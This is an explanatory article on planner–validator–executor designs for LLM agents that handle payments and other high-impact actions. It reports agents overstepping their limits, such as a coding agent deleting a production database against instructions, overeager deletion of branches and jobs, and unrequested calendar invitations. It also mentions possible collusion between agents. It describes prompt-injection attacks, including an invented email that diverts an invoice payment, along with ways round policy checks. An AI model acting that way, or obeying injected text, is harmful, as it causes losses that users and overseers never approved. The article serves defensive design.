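# Separating planner, validator and executor in AI agents that take high-impact decisions

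## The three roles and how a decision passes through them

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, chooses steps and acts through software tools. The tools can search a database, send an email, run a command on a server or move money. Jing (2026) writes in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* that people can correct a chatbot's wrong answer before anyone acts on it, whereas an agent that errs has already acted. This difference matters most for high-impact actions, meaning those that are hard to reverse or that materially affect a person's money, rights or employment. Examples include paying a supplier, filing a document with a court and rejecting a job applicant.

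Some developers split the agent into components with different powers. A planner turns a goal into proposed actions but cannot carry them out. A validator, which can be software or a person, allows a proposed action or plan, refuses it, or escalates it to someone with more authority. An executor holds the credentials (the passwords and keys needed to access the bank or database) and carries out approved actions. TechTarget's trade-press article *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution* describes this as a move from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act". Names for the roles vary in the literature, where the validator is also called a "verifier", "policy gate" or "gatekeeper".

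The roles are separated by what each can access. If a planner holds the bank password and only its instructions forbid using it, the planner and executor are still one component. Jing tested this instruction-only approach on three commercial models, and they allowed most of the dangerous operations.

### The loop that the design replaces

The usual starting point for an agent is a single loop, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) named *ReAct* for its mix of reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought and then an action. Software carries out the action and adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads before its next thought. In the paper's notation, the context at step t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where o is an observation and a is an action, and the model draws its next action from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). The new idea was to count thoughts as actions,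 alongside tool calls. A thought changes nothing in the outside world and only lengthens the context for the next step.

The loop is good at adapting. In tests by Yao and colleagues, an agent using the loop, with one or two worked examples in its prompt, beat systems trained by imitation and reinforcement learning by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld, a household game played in text, and by 10 points on WebShop, a simulated online shop. They also examined a sample of wrong answers on a question-answering test. None of the loop's failures came from invented facts, compared with 56% for the same model reasoning without tools. Bad reasoning, which included repeating the same step over and over, accounted for 47% of the loop's failures.

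All of this depends on the agent using each observation to choose its next action, which also creates the danger. A stranger who wrote the web page or email the agent has just read has some influence over what it does next.

### What a fixed plan protects

Prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a web page might contain a line telling the agent to forget its task and send the user's chat history to another address. The model may comply because it receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, compare the attack to SQL injection, in which somebody types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current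 language models can offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection, so they propose restricting agents so that any untrusted text they read cannot trigger a consequential action.

One of their patterns is plan-then-execute. The model writes its full list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside, and the system runs only that list. Their example is an assistant whose user asks it to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls, one to read the calendar and one to send an email to John Doe's address, with the body left blank for now. Instructions that an attacker has planted in a calendar entry cannot add a third call or redirect the email, because the plan fixed the calls and the address beforehand. They can, however, completely rewrite the body of the email.

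Security engineers call this protection control-flow integrity, meaning that malicious data cannot change the order of operations. An attacker can still alter the data itself, and can also influence the planning stage if the malicious text is already in the user's request, perhaps because the user pasted it from a website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe stricter patterns that reduce this exposure. In the dual-LLM pattern, a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text and stores its answer in a variable, which the planning model can pass along without seeing the contents. In code-then-execute, the approach used by a system named CaMeL, the model writes a whole program in advance. Even then, the planted calendar entry can change what John Doe reads.

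That may be tolerable for a meeting schedule, but it is less so when the unprotected data is an account number. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on an agent's tool calls. In its tests on a simulated bank, injected text still diverted payments to known payees with the checks in place. Each of those payments was an ordinary operation to a wrong but acceptable-looking recipient.

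### Checking the plan before it runs

A fixed plan can also be a bad one. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), an engineering guide to plan-then-execute, therefore adds an optional verifier that inspects the plan before the executor starts. The verifier may be a human expert, another language model, a small rule-based model or a static analysis engine (software that examines a program without running it). A second optional role, the refiner, fixes the problems the verifier finds. When the verifier is a model, the guide recommends giving it a different prompt, persona or underlying model from the planner's, so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

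For the riskiest work, the guide recommends a variant it calls Plan-Validate-Execute, in which a human expert approves the whole plan before any step runs. This is because language models produce plans that are "convincingly wrong", meaning well organised and confident but mistaken. If the plan is wrong, supervising each step only ensures that the agent carries out the mistake faithfully. However, the guide also cites research in which users who took part in planning were sometimes swayed by the model's confidence and made plans worse, while users who approved single concrete actions caught errors well. It therefore recommends automatic planning with human supervision of execution for many critical systems, and adds approval of the full plan where the stakes are highest.

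Re-planning conflicts with the guide's security argument, which depends on the planner finishing before it sees any outside text. Del Rosario and colleagues call re-planning crucial because tools fail and early results upset later steps. In the loop they describe, a model receives the goal, the old plan and the results of every step so far, and those results contain outside text. To allow re-planning and keep the protection, a design needs a frozen plan, meaning one that cannot change after approval without going through validation again. Repeating validation adds delay to a pattern that is already slow to start. Del Rosario and colleagues put a single planning call for a complex task at 3,000 to 4,500 tokens (the word fragments in which model providers count usage), all used before the first action.

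### A supplier invoice, step by step

The following invented case involves a common type of payment fraud. A clerk asks an agent to pay invoice 7731, for 48,000 dollars, from a supplier of machine parts. The invoice has an email attached, apparently from the supplier, with notice of a change of bank and a new account number. The planner has seen the clerk's request but not the invoice or the email. It proposes three steps.

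| Step | Operation | Target | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read document | Invoice 7731 and attachments | Return amount, purchase order number, account number |
| 2 | Read record | The purchase order named in step 1 | Return supplier, amount, status |
| 3 | Create payment | Supplier S-204 | Amount and account from step 1; invoice 7731 |

Each row is a structured action, which records the operation, target and arguments in typed fields instead of free text. Jing's architecture also uses structured actions, with operations drawn from a closed list, so the validator never has to work out what a line of shell code would do. The benefit is even clearer for payments, because a validator can check an account number in a field against a ledger but can do much less with a sentence about settling the invoice using the supplier's updated details.

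Steps 1 and 2 only read, and the validator allows them. Software then fills in the blanks in step 3. The email is the most recent document that gives an account number, so the software puts the new account into the payment. The plan's steps and their order are unchanged, and a validator that checked only the plan, with its blanks unfilled, would never have seen the new account. The validator therefore has to check step 3 again once its arguments are complete.

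The company has four rules for payments:

1. **Approved payee.** Deny unless the supplier is on the approved list.
2. **Purchase order.** Deny unless supplier and amount match an open purchase order.
3. **Recent change of account.** Deny if the account differs from the one on file, or if the one on file changed within the past 30 days.
4. **Large sums.** Above 25,000 dollars, ask a human.

Every rule returns allow, ask or deny, and the strictest result applies. The table compares the payment as first proposed with the same payment made to the account the company has on file, which has not changed for two years.

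| Rule | Account from the email | Account on file |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payee | Allow | Allow |
| Purchase order | Allow | Allow |
| Recent change of account | Deny | Allow |
| Large sums | Ask | Ask |
| **Verdict** | **Deny** | **Ask** |

Only one rule stops the fraud. The supplier and the order are both real, so the payment passes the approved-payee and purchase-order rules, and the rule on large sums would have stopped it only if a manager noticed the unfamiliar account number. The purchase-order rule would be the useful one against the diverted payments in *NOMOS*, because money sent to another approved supplier with an old, stable account passes rules 1 and 3.

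Rule 3 works only if the validator looks up the account history in the company's own records. If it took the date of the last change from the proposal, that date could have come from the email too. A fraudster can still get past the rule by persuading an employee to update the supplier's record and then waiting 31 days. If the supplier really had changed banks, the verdict would be a false denial (the refusal of a legitimate action), and the supplier would go unpaid until somebody confirmed the change by telephone.

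When the validator denies a proposal, it gives the planner a reason and sends nothing to the executor. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, the verifier either accepts a candidate plan or returns a structured rejection, after which the planner can revise. This feedback is a risk if the planner has already read the hostile text, because it could keep trying until something passes. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) also returns diagnostics for rejected proposals, but it counts every rejection toward the agent's limit on total decisions, so guessing uses up that limit.

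Here the planner comes back with the account on file. The verdict is ask, and a finance manager sees the supplier, amount, account and purchase order and approves. (An invoice for 9,000 dollars to the same account would have gone through without the manager.) The executor now receives the following, and only this:

- the completed action: pay supplier S-204 48,000 dollars, to the account on file, for invoice 7731
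- the approval, with the manager's identity, the policy version and an expiry time, valid once and for this exact action

The executor does not receive the email, the invoice or the planner's reasoning, so their text cannot directly change what it does. It is also simple enough to work without a language model. The system stores the proposal, the policy version, the facts it looked up, the verdict, the approval and the bank's response together as the decision record.

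### Where the idea comes from

Bookkeepers applied this principle long before there were computers. A clerk who prepares a payment voucher does not issue the cheque for it, though the same clerk may issue cheques for a colleague's vouchers. Auditors call this separation of duties, which means that no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. Jing names the architecture after the Three Departments of historical China, where one office drafted, another reviewed and a third executed, but claims the analogy only as inspiration.

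The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the principle in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Under control AC-5, organisations identify the duties that need separating and set access rights to match. This is meant to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", but two people who collude can still cheat. Another control, dual authorization, requires two authorised individuals to approve certain actions, and NIST suggests rotating this duty among staff to make collusion harder. Waters (2025) reported in *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* that NIST announced plans in August 2025 to adapt the 800-53 controls to AI, citing autonomous agents among its concerns.

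The concept of a reference monitor, from computer security, describes what the checker should be like. NIST draws on this concept for mandatory access control. Every access must pass through the monitor, the parties it controls cannot tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to examine in full. Jing's implementation, for example, has 1,635 lines of Python and a policy file with 17 rules, both stored where the agent cannot write. No language model is small enough to examine in full, and defenders of rule-based checking emphasize this.

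In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles that closely fit the invoice case. They say a system should check every access, refuse by default, give each program only the privileges it needs and, where possible, use a lock that needs two keys. Their glossary defines a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to an object, which is close to what the executor requires before it pays. The rule on large sums is an example of what they call a "prescript", a rule that must be followed before access and that allows for human judgment about whether the access is needed.

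Much of the early research on computer security focused on military secrecy, which depends on controlling who can read a document. In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that businesses care more about who can alter a record. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* lists the three foundations of the policy they proposed: separation of duties, well-formed transactions (changes to data only through approved procedures) and an audit trail. The agent design uses all three, with structured actions serving as the well-formed transactions and the decision record as the audit trail.

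OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines, is probably the closest working precedent for this separation. It once ran entirely with full system privileges, so a single bug could give an attacker control of the whole machine. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003), Provos, Friedl and Honeyman split it into an unprivileged worker that deals with the network and a small privileged monitor. According to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, the worker can request only operations on a fixed list, some only once and some only after supplying a valid username, and the designer should assume that an attacker already controls the worker. Provos and colleagues report that the split also blocked vulnerabilities in earlier versions that were still undiscovered when they built it.

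An agent designer can adopt the fixed list, the one-time permissions and the distrust of the worker, but the guarantee is harder to transfer. Logging a user in takes a handful of operations, and the monitor can define exactly how each should be used. But "create payment" is the correct operation for both an honest invoice and a fraudulent one. Telling the two apart requires facts about the world.

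### Where designers disagree

The validator can be ordinary code, a language model or a person. A rule-based validator, written in code, gives the same verdict whenever the action, the policy and the recorded facts are the same. A model validator reads the proposal and judges it. Working systems often combine these types. In *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, code checks an action's arguments, preconditions and authorization before it runs, and a model then judges whether the record of the run supports the claimed result. In *PlanTwin* (2026), a model in the cloud plans, and a trusted local gatekeeper checks every step and refers ambiguous or high-risk ones to a human. The gatekeeper also executes the steps it approves, so the validator and the executor are one component, and the separation protects only against the planner.

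Opinions differ as much on how free the executor should be. Del Rosario and colleagues accept anything from a simple loop of function calls to a complete ReAct agent working inside each step of the plan. The planner prompt in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) is stricter and requires a plan that leaves the executor "ZERO judgment calls". Strictness is a drawback when the plan is poor. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that agents fail both by departing from a sound plan and by faithfully following one that does not suit the task. In that study, matching the executor to the type of plan raised success on ALFWorld from 0.48 to 0.92, which suggests that much can go wrong after planning. *Prefix Executability* accordingly scores only the actions the executor emits, whatever plan the verifier accepted.

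The remaining disagreement is over whether separate components are independent. Human separation of duties assumes two people who judge separately and have their own reasons to be careful. Two language models may share training data, a developer or the same weights. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* allows the model that made the execution decisions to verify them as well. Such a pair could show correlated error, a tendency to be wrong on the same cases, without any intent, or they might collude, coordinating in a way that defeats the check. Jing cites an industry analyst's warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another, but leaves collusion between agents outside the scope of the tests.

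## The case for a validator made of fixed rules

Supporters of the rule-based validator object to using a language model as the gatekeeper because an attacker can manipulate it and because it can judge the same case differently on two runs. They would let the model plan but have ordinary code, which the model cannot alter, decide which actions are allowed. A sentence hidden in an email may lead a planner to conclude that a supplier has changed banks, but it has no effect on code that compares two account numbers.

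Microsoft chose fixed rules for its Agent Governance Toolkit, software that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against policy before they run. Its engineers explain the choice in *ADR 0004* (2026), an architecture decision record, which is a short note on a design choice and the reasons for it. They kept language models out of the allow-or-deny step because decisions there "cannot depend on model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". A validator that calls a model over the network cannot decide anything while the model is down. The engineers also wanted speed. They cite documentation that puts a rule check at under a millisecond and model-based guards at tens to hundreds of milliseconds, a delay that would recur at every action. They accept the drawback that any judgment that depends on reading free text has to happen elsewhere, for example when people draft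 the policy or review the results of a trial run.

In *From Alignment to Access Control*, Baracaldo (2026) calls the alternative "Pretty Please" enforcement, in which a developer writes the policy into a prompt and asks the model to follow it. In one example, a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Baracaldo argues that ordinary access control could have prevented this. Like Jing's tests, the incident is good evidence against relying on instructions to the acting agent. It is weaker evidence against a separate model validator, which only judges proposals and has no database access to misuse.

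### From proposal to verdict

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a rule-based validator as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the validator sits in a gateway between the agent and its tools, so a security team can change the rules without touching the agent's code. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the procedure for combining them. With the addition of the facts that the invoice case needs, a decision goes like this:

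1. The planner submits a structured action, such as the payment of invoice 7731.
2. The validator fetches the facts it needs from places where the planner cannot write, such as the supplier ledger.
3. It evaluates every rule that applies to the action. Cedar rules cannot refer to one another, so their order makes no difference.
4. If any "forbid" rule matches, the verdict is deny, however many "permit" rules also match.
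5. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the verdict is allow.
6. If nothing matches, the verdict is deny. A validator with no rules at all therefore refuses everything.

Two of the invoice rules from the previous section could look like this in simplified form:

```
Rule A
PERMIT  create_payment
WHEN    supplier is on the approved list
AND     purchase order is open
AND     amount = amount on purchase order

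Rule B
FORBID  create_payment
UNLESS  account = account on file for this supplier
AND     account on file last changed more than 30 days ago
```

The payment to the account in the email matches both rules, so the prohibition wins.

The wording of rule B matters when data is missing. Suppose the supplier's record has no date for the last change of account. Nothing shows that the account is more than 30 days old, so the "unless" condition fails and the rule forbids the payment. If the rule had instead said "forbid when the account changed within the past 30 days", an engine that treats a comparison with a missing date as false would have skipped the prohibition, and rule A would have let the payment through. Denying by default blocks payments that no rule permits, but it doesn't help when a prohibition fails to apply and another rule permits the payment. The rule's author therefore has to write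 each prohibition so that it still applies when data is missing.

### Mistakes as well as attacks

Planners also propose actions that cannot work. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) measured how often this happens by giving four models 50 tasks in plain language, such as assigning patients to hospital beds or spreading traffic across servers, and checking every action against a formal description of the task that the models never saw. Each action had preconditions. For instance, a server needs spare capacity before it can take more traffic. With every prompting method tested, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions did not hold.

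In another version, the models acted step by step, and a second call to the same model reviewed each action before it took effect. This critic barely reduced failures from violated preconditions, which ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with the critic and 67% without it. Its rejections also used up the agent's limited calls, so 15% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% without the critic. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not look up the current state.

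Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues conclude that the model should not decide whether to monitor execution, and that a sound validator should intercept any action with an unmet precondition before it runs. They did not test whether agents would recover after a refusal. Their models, from the GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 families, are old and were not trained for long reasoning, so current models may well break fewer preconditions. The finding about the critic will probably hold up better, because a critic with no new facts has little to add. But the experiment had a complete formal description of each task. Few accounts departments have one, and somebody would have to write it before a validator could enforce it.

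### Where an argument came from

Rule B works because the company keeps a ledger of supplier accounts. A new recipient has no ledger entry to compare against, but a validator can instead check where the account number came from.

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built this check into a system that authorises every tool call separately. The policy's author marks the user's instruction and certain application fields as trusted, and free text from documents or tools as untrusted. The author also lists the arguments that need protection, such as the recipient of a payment. The system records the source of each value and refuses a protected argument whose value appears only in untrusted text. In the invoice case, the new account number appears only in the email, so the system would refuse the payment. It would accept the same number if the clerk had copied it into the request,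 so a fraudster who fools the clerk also gets past the check.

Origin is one of seven conditions, and a call must meet all of them. The others are that:

- the system has not isolated the agent for earlier misbehaviour
- the tool is in the catalogue
- the declared purpose is on the tool's list
- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the required earlier steps have taken place in the same session
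- the call would not complete a forbidden combination of powers

A successful request receives a signed token. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The token as defined specifies the action and the resource but not the recipient or the amount, so it is less restrictive than the approval in the invoice case, which was valid only for the exact payment the manager saw.

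The trust score defends against agents that keep guessing. It starts at 0.8, falls by 30% after each denial and recovers by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal outcome. Three denials in a row reduce it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27, and the agent then loses all access. False denials also carry a heavy penalty. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so on the default settings one mistaken denial would block further payments until the agent had completed 79 normal actions in a row.

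Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the system on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Each check took well under a millisecond, which supports Microsoft's claim about speed. The system also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. Each result comes from a single run.

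Some of the attacks that still worked targeted only the agent's written answer, which no check on tools can stop. The others used an argument the policy did not protect or a field it had not labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao classify these as policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. The distinction is fair, although a company can still lose money through a policy gap.

### Allowed one at a time, forbidden together

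An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to email people outside the company. If it does one after the other, it may leak the file. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that existing policy engines miss this because they evaluate each request without considering earlier ones. They also tend to check only the latest caller, though a person may have delegated the task to a planner that delegated it to an executor. And they return only yes or no, so they cannot narrow an action or pass it to a human.

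In Tallam's design, one "reasoning plane" evaluates the plan, the chain of delegation and the session history together. Four other planes, for the network, identity, devices and data, carry out its decision, and an action goes ahead only if every plane concerned confirms its part. Tallam gives an informal argument, not a proof, that the design is correct. The measurements cover the core of the policy engine, and the design has not yet been tested with live agents.

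Amazon has since addressed the missing history. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes Dogwood, a new language in which a rule can depend on what the agent has already done. Every valid Cedar rule also works in Dogwood. In one example from AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, an agent may transfer money only to an account that a balance lookup returned within the past hour. This stops the agent from paying an account number it made up. It would not stop an agent that had first looked up the attacker's account because of injected text, if that account was at the same bank. The history can also stand in for the "ask" verdict that Cedar lacks. AWS's *Temporal policies* includes a rule that permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and the same number of shares was granted in the previous hour.

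Rules that depend on earlier actions are harder to get right. InfoQ describes a mistake that AWS warns about in a rule capping total transfers at 5,000 dollars. If the rule adds up completed transfers, an agent can send three 2,000-dollar requests at once, and all three pass because none has completed yet. A one-word change, so that the rule adds up requests instead, makes the third one fail.

There are other limits that matter for high-impact actions:

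- **Sessions.** The caller supplies the session's identifier and can reset a spending cap by starting a new session. AWS warns that such caps are no barrier to a determined caller. If the planner controls the identifier, it controls the cap.
- **Time.** A rule can look back 24 hours at most, as AWS notes in its list of quotas. The 30 days in rule B have to come from the ledger.
- **People.** A rule can count approvals but cannot tell whether they came from different people, according to AWS. Two approvals from one manager would satisfy it, which defeats NIST's control requiring two authorised individuals.

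The last drawback affects the case for fixed rules more directly, because it limits people's ability to analyse the rules before relying on them. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who forbid an agent from holding certain pairs of permissions in the same session, ran an analyser over a customer-service policy with eight permissions. It checked all 28 pairs and found no way to combine sensitive data with an outside channel. It also found that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the rules for that permission contradicted each other. Cedar has comparable tools, but they do not work on rules that use history, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A company that uses Dogwood to forbid dangerous sequences gives up some of its ability to prove that its policy is sound.

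### What fits in a rule

Baracaldo sorts policies by how precisely people can state them and how firmly a machine can enforce them. Code can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a policy like "Prevent hateful speech" needs a trained classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. Nobody has a deterministic way to stop a chatbot from flattering its users. Someone has to break laws such as the EU's data protection regulation into smaller requirements before a machine can enforce them.

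The invoice rules are precise because each compares one recorded value with another, but "treat the customer fairly" does not specify values to compare. A bank could substitute specific rules, such as the same refund limit for everyone, or no late fee without a notice sent beforehand. An agent could obey all of these and still refuse a bereaved customer the extra time it had given to someone in a similar position. The code cannot detect this unless someone has decided in advance which circumstances count as similar and added fields for them to the record. The substitute rules are still worth having because they prevent some unfair treatment, but a rule-based validator will approve any unfair decision that complies with them.

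Microsoft leaves such judgments to people outside the enforcement step. In AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, by contrast, a rule can use a score that a guardrail computes during the check, such as the likelihood that a text is an attack. Guardrails of this kind are usually trained classifiers. Ordinary code still compares the score with a threshold, and the same score always produces the same verdict, but the first complaint about models applies again, because an attacker can try to word the text to get a low score.

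### Who writes the rules

Even a simple policy can change meaning when it is translated into a formal rule. AWS illustrates Cedar with a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule permits only amounts under $500. It would wrongly deny every refund of exactly $500. A search for contradictions would not find the mistake because the rule is consistent with itself, so someone has to compare the rule with what the company meant.

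Companies can now have software do the drafting. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a customer can describe a rule in plain English, and the service turns it into Cedar and checks whether the result is too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have a language model draft the entire policy from descriptions of the tools, records of normal tasks and records of attacks that got through. A solver named Z3, a program that searches for values meeting a set of logical conditions, then tests the draft against safety requirements fixed in advance. For each requirement it looks for a case that satisfies

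∃ r, v : Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬Safe(r, v)

Here r is a possible set of facts and v is the verdict the policy gives for them. Any solution is a case in which the policy would break the requirement, so the model has to revise the draft. When no solutions remain, administrators review the policy, and then code enforces it.

While the agent is running, a model's only remaining job is to determine facts that can require reading, such as whether an argument came from untrusted text. The model picks its answer from a fixed list, and the code bases its verdict on the recorded answer. If an attacker misleads the model, the code will apply a sound rule to a wrong answer.

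No attack succeeded in Zhang and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, and at most 0.7% did on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 88% to 76% on AgentDojo and from 77% to 60% on AgentDyn. When the policy written for AgentDojo was used on AgentDyn, it still blocked every attack, but the agent completed only 10% of the tasks. A company would therefore need new policies drafted, and people to approve them, whenever its tools or tasks changed much.

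Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, object to letting agents write the policies that bind agents. The program that drafts a policy and the program that must obey it may be separate, but they belong to the same class, and the policy exists because nobody trusts that class. An attacker can also reach both. In the systems Lee and Lee work on, which companies use to exchange trade documents, a drafting agent reads a firm's database, where a column name could contain an injected instruction. Their principle is that an agent may be subject to policy but never its author, meaning whoever makes the policy binding. A model may therefore write drafts as long as it cannot publish them.

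ActGov meets this standard when administrators confirm the policy. The model can still influence what they confirm, and the solver is only a partial safeguard because it tests only the requirements that somebody wrote down. Lee and Lee show that an attacker might only need to change how data is classified. In their example, an agreement on certificates of origin sorts fields into public facts, commercial quantities and identities, and requires the system to mask identities. They made six edits that each moved one identity field, such as the name of the recipient of the goods, into a less protected class. All six changed what an agent could read but left the policy's text unchanged, so a checker that compared the old policy with the new one passed them all. The invoice case has the same weakness. If someone relabelled the supplier's emails as trusted, AgentCap's check on origin would let the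 fraudulent account through, even though the rule for payments had not changed.

Lee and Lee wrote these edits themselves and tested them in their own model of such a system, so the result shows that relabelling can have this effect but not how often it does. They propose treating labels as part of the policy and sending every label change to two human approvers. This takes a lot of people. In their simulations, a central office needed one approver for every 20 to 138 participating organisations, depending on how many drafts each submitted. They warn that if drafts arrive faster than approvers can read them, approvers will rubber-stamp them, and an attacker who can shape a draft can in effect publish the policy.

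## The case for a validator that is a language model

Supporters of a language-model validator argue that any rules written in advance would miss many harmful actions, because the same action can be right in one conversation and wrong in another. The validator has to read the conversation to tell the difference.

Suppose the clerk from the invoice case tells the agent that half the parts in the last delivery from S-204 were missing and that the supplier has not yet replied about it. The clerk then tells the agent to "deal with their invoices". The agent finds invoice 7802, which covers that delivery, and an email from the supplier asking for full payment today, and it proposes to pay.

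| Rule | Facts about invoice 7802 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approved payee | S-204 is on the list | Allow |
| Purchase order | Supplier and amount match an open order | Allow |
| Recent change of account | Account on file, unchanged for two years | Allow |
| Large sums | 9,000 dollars | Allow |

The payment goes out without a manager seeing it, even though the clerk is disputing the delivery and may not have meant "pay" by "deal with". The company should probably add a fifth rule that requires a record of full delivery. But that rule works only if the warehouse has recorded the shortage, and it may not help in the next case, where the clerk might only want an invoice summarised.

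Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's log of incidents with its own coding agent. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. Another said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Deleting branches and jobs is normal, so a rule against it would also block people who wanted to do it. Anthropic calls the agent's behaviour overeager, meaning that it tries to help but goes further than the user would approve.

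Customer-service policies suggest that permission often depends on context. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) examined what a validator would need to know to enforce each requirement in the policies of the τ²-bench benchmark. The proposed tool call alone was enough for 14 of 43 requirements in the airline policy and none of the 28 in the retail policy. Code could still enforce the half of the retail requirements that depend only on a lookup, such as whether an order is still pending. But 13 of the 28 depend on the conversation, for example on whether the customer said yes.

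### What the validator reads

If a model validator reads everything the planner has read, an email that misled the planner may mislead the validator too. Designers therefore restrict what the validator receives, but each restriction has a drawback.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to treat an action as "implicitly approved" by the user, or the results of tool calls, through which most hostile text enters. When Anthropic added both, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

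The clerk's message and the proposed payment would be enough for the classifier to flag invoice 7802, but not the earlier invoice, 7731, because the classifier cannot tell whether an account number came from the ledger or from an email. Anthropic accepts this limitation. A company with a supplier ledger can use a rule to catch the cases the classifier misses for this reason.

The reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reads more. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their outputs, and the exact action proposed, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, though it rarely does. A reviewer like this could trace the account number to the email, but only by reading the fraudster's text.

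Lindy sells an AI assistant for email and calendars. In *AI Agent Guardrails*, the company's own account, Aziz reports that during internal testing the chief executive's assistant sent a dozen calendar invitations he had never requested. Telling the agent in its prompt not to act unasked worked only some of the time. Now, before most actions that affect a third party, the agent has to write a justification with quotations from the task history. The validator treats this as "a claim, not evidence" and checks it against the history.

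Lindy's validator also follows the principle that only the user can authorise an action. A request from a client or vendor doesn't count, however reasonable it sounds. This principle fits invoice 7802 well, because the supplier was the only person who clearly asked for it to be paid.

### The same model or another

Lindy's engineering lead objected that a model asked to judge its own decision should give much the same answer. The chief executive replied that the model answers a different question under each prompt, one about what would help and the other about whether anybody asked for it. Aziz reports that the problem went away after release but gives no error rate from real use. The validator's test suite has 60 cases, and Lindy requires only 75% accuracy for general actions.

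A later version of Lindy's validator weakens the chief executive's argument. Lindy gives it the agent's system prompt and list of tools, and adds only the request for a verdict, because reusing text that the model provider has already processed saves money. The validator could then call the email tool and send the message it is supposed to judge, so Lindy added a guard that rejects every call except the verdict.

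Kang and colleagues provide better evidence for a second call. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier. On tasks that called for a permitted change, an agent with a complete map of the procedure but no separate verifier did no better than an agent without the map. With both the map and the verifier, the agent did much better. Some of the improvement may have come from ordinary code, which tracked how far each request had got.

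*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an Isotopes AI product that analyses financial data. A planner writes a plan with criteria for success, a person approves it, and other agents write and run the code. Critics then judge the work against the criteria, and any critic can veto it and send it back. The product uses models from different companies to reduce the chance that shared training gives them the same blind spots.

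Of 522 customer sessions, 130 needed no correction and 351 succeeded after a critic's veto. Users rejected the results of the other 41, so the success rate was 92.1%. Retries accounted for 38.6% of the fees in the 392 sessions that needed correction.

These figures are weaker evidence about validators than they seem. A result counted as a success if the user did not reject it. The critic that reviews code was responsible for 337 of the 351 recoveries, and it mostly dealt with programming errors. The critic that compares the finished output with what the user wanted is closer to a validator, and it caught only 7 of the 48 faulty results that reached it.

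In a separate trial on matching invoices to expenses, the system was right in 18 of 20 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for a single model. But in a worked example, its critic caught missing invoice numbers, dates and amounts, which ordinary code can detect. The researchers were testing their own company's product and did not measure how often critics rejected good work.

### Veto or advice

A validator that only advises leaves the final decision to the component it is checking. PolicyGuide, built by Kang and colleagues, comes close to this design, and its results show that advice can still be useful.

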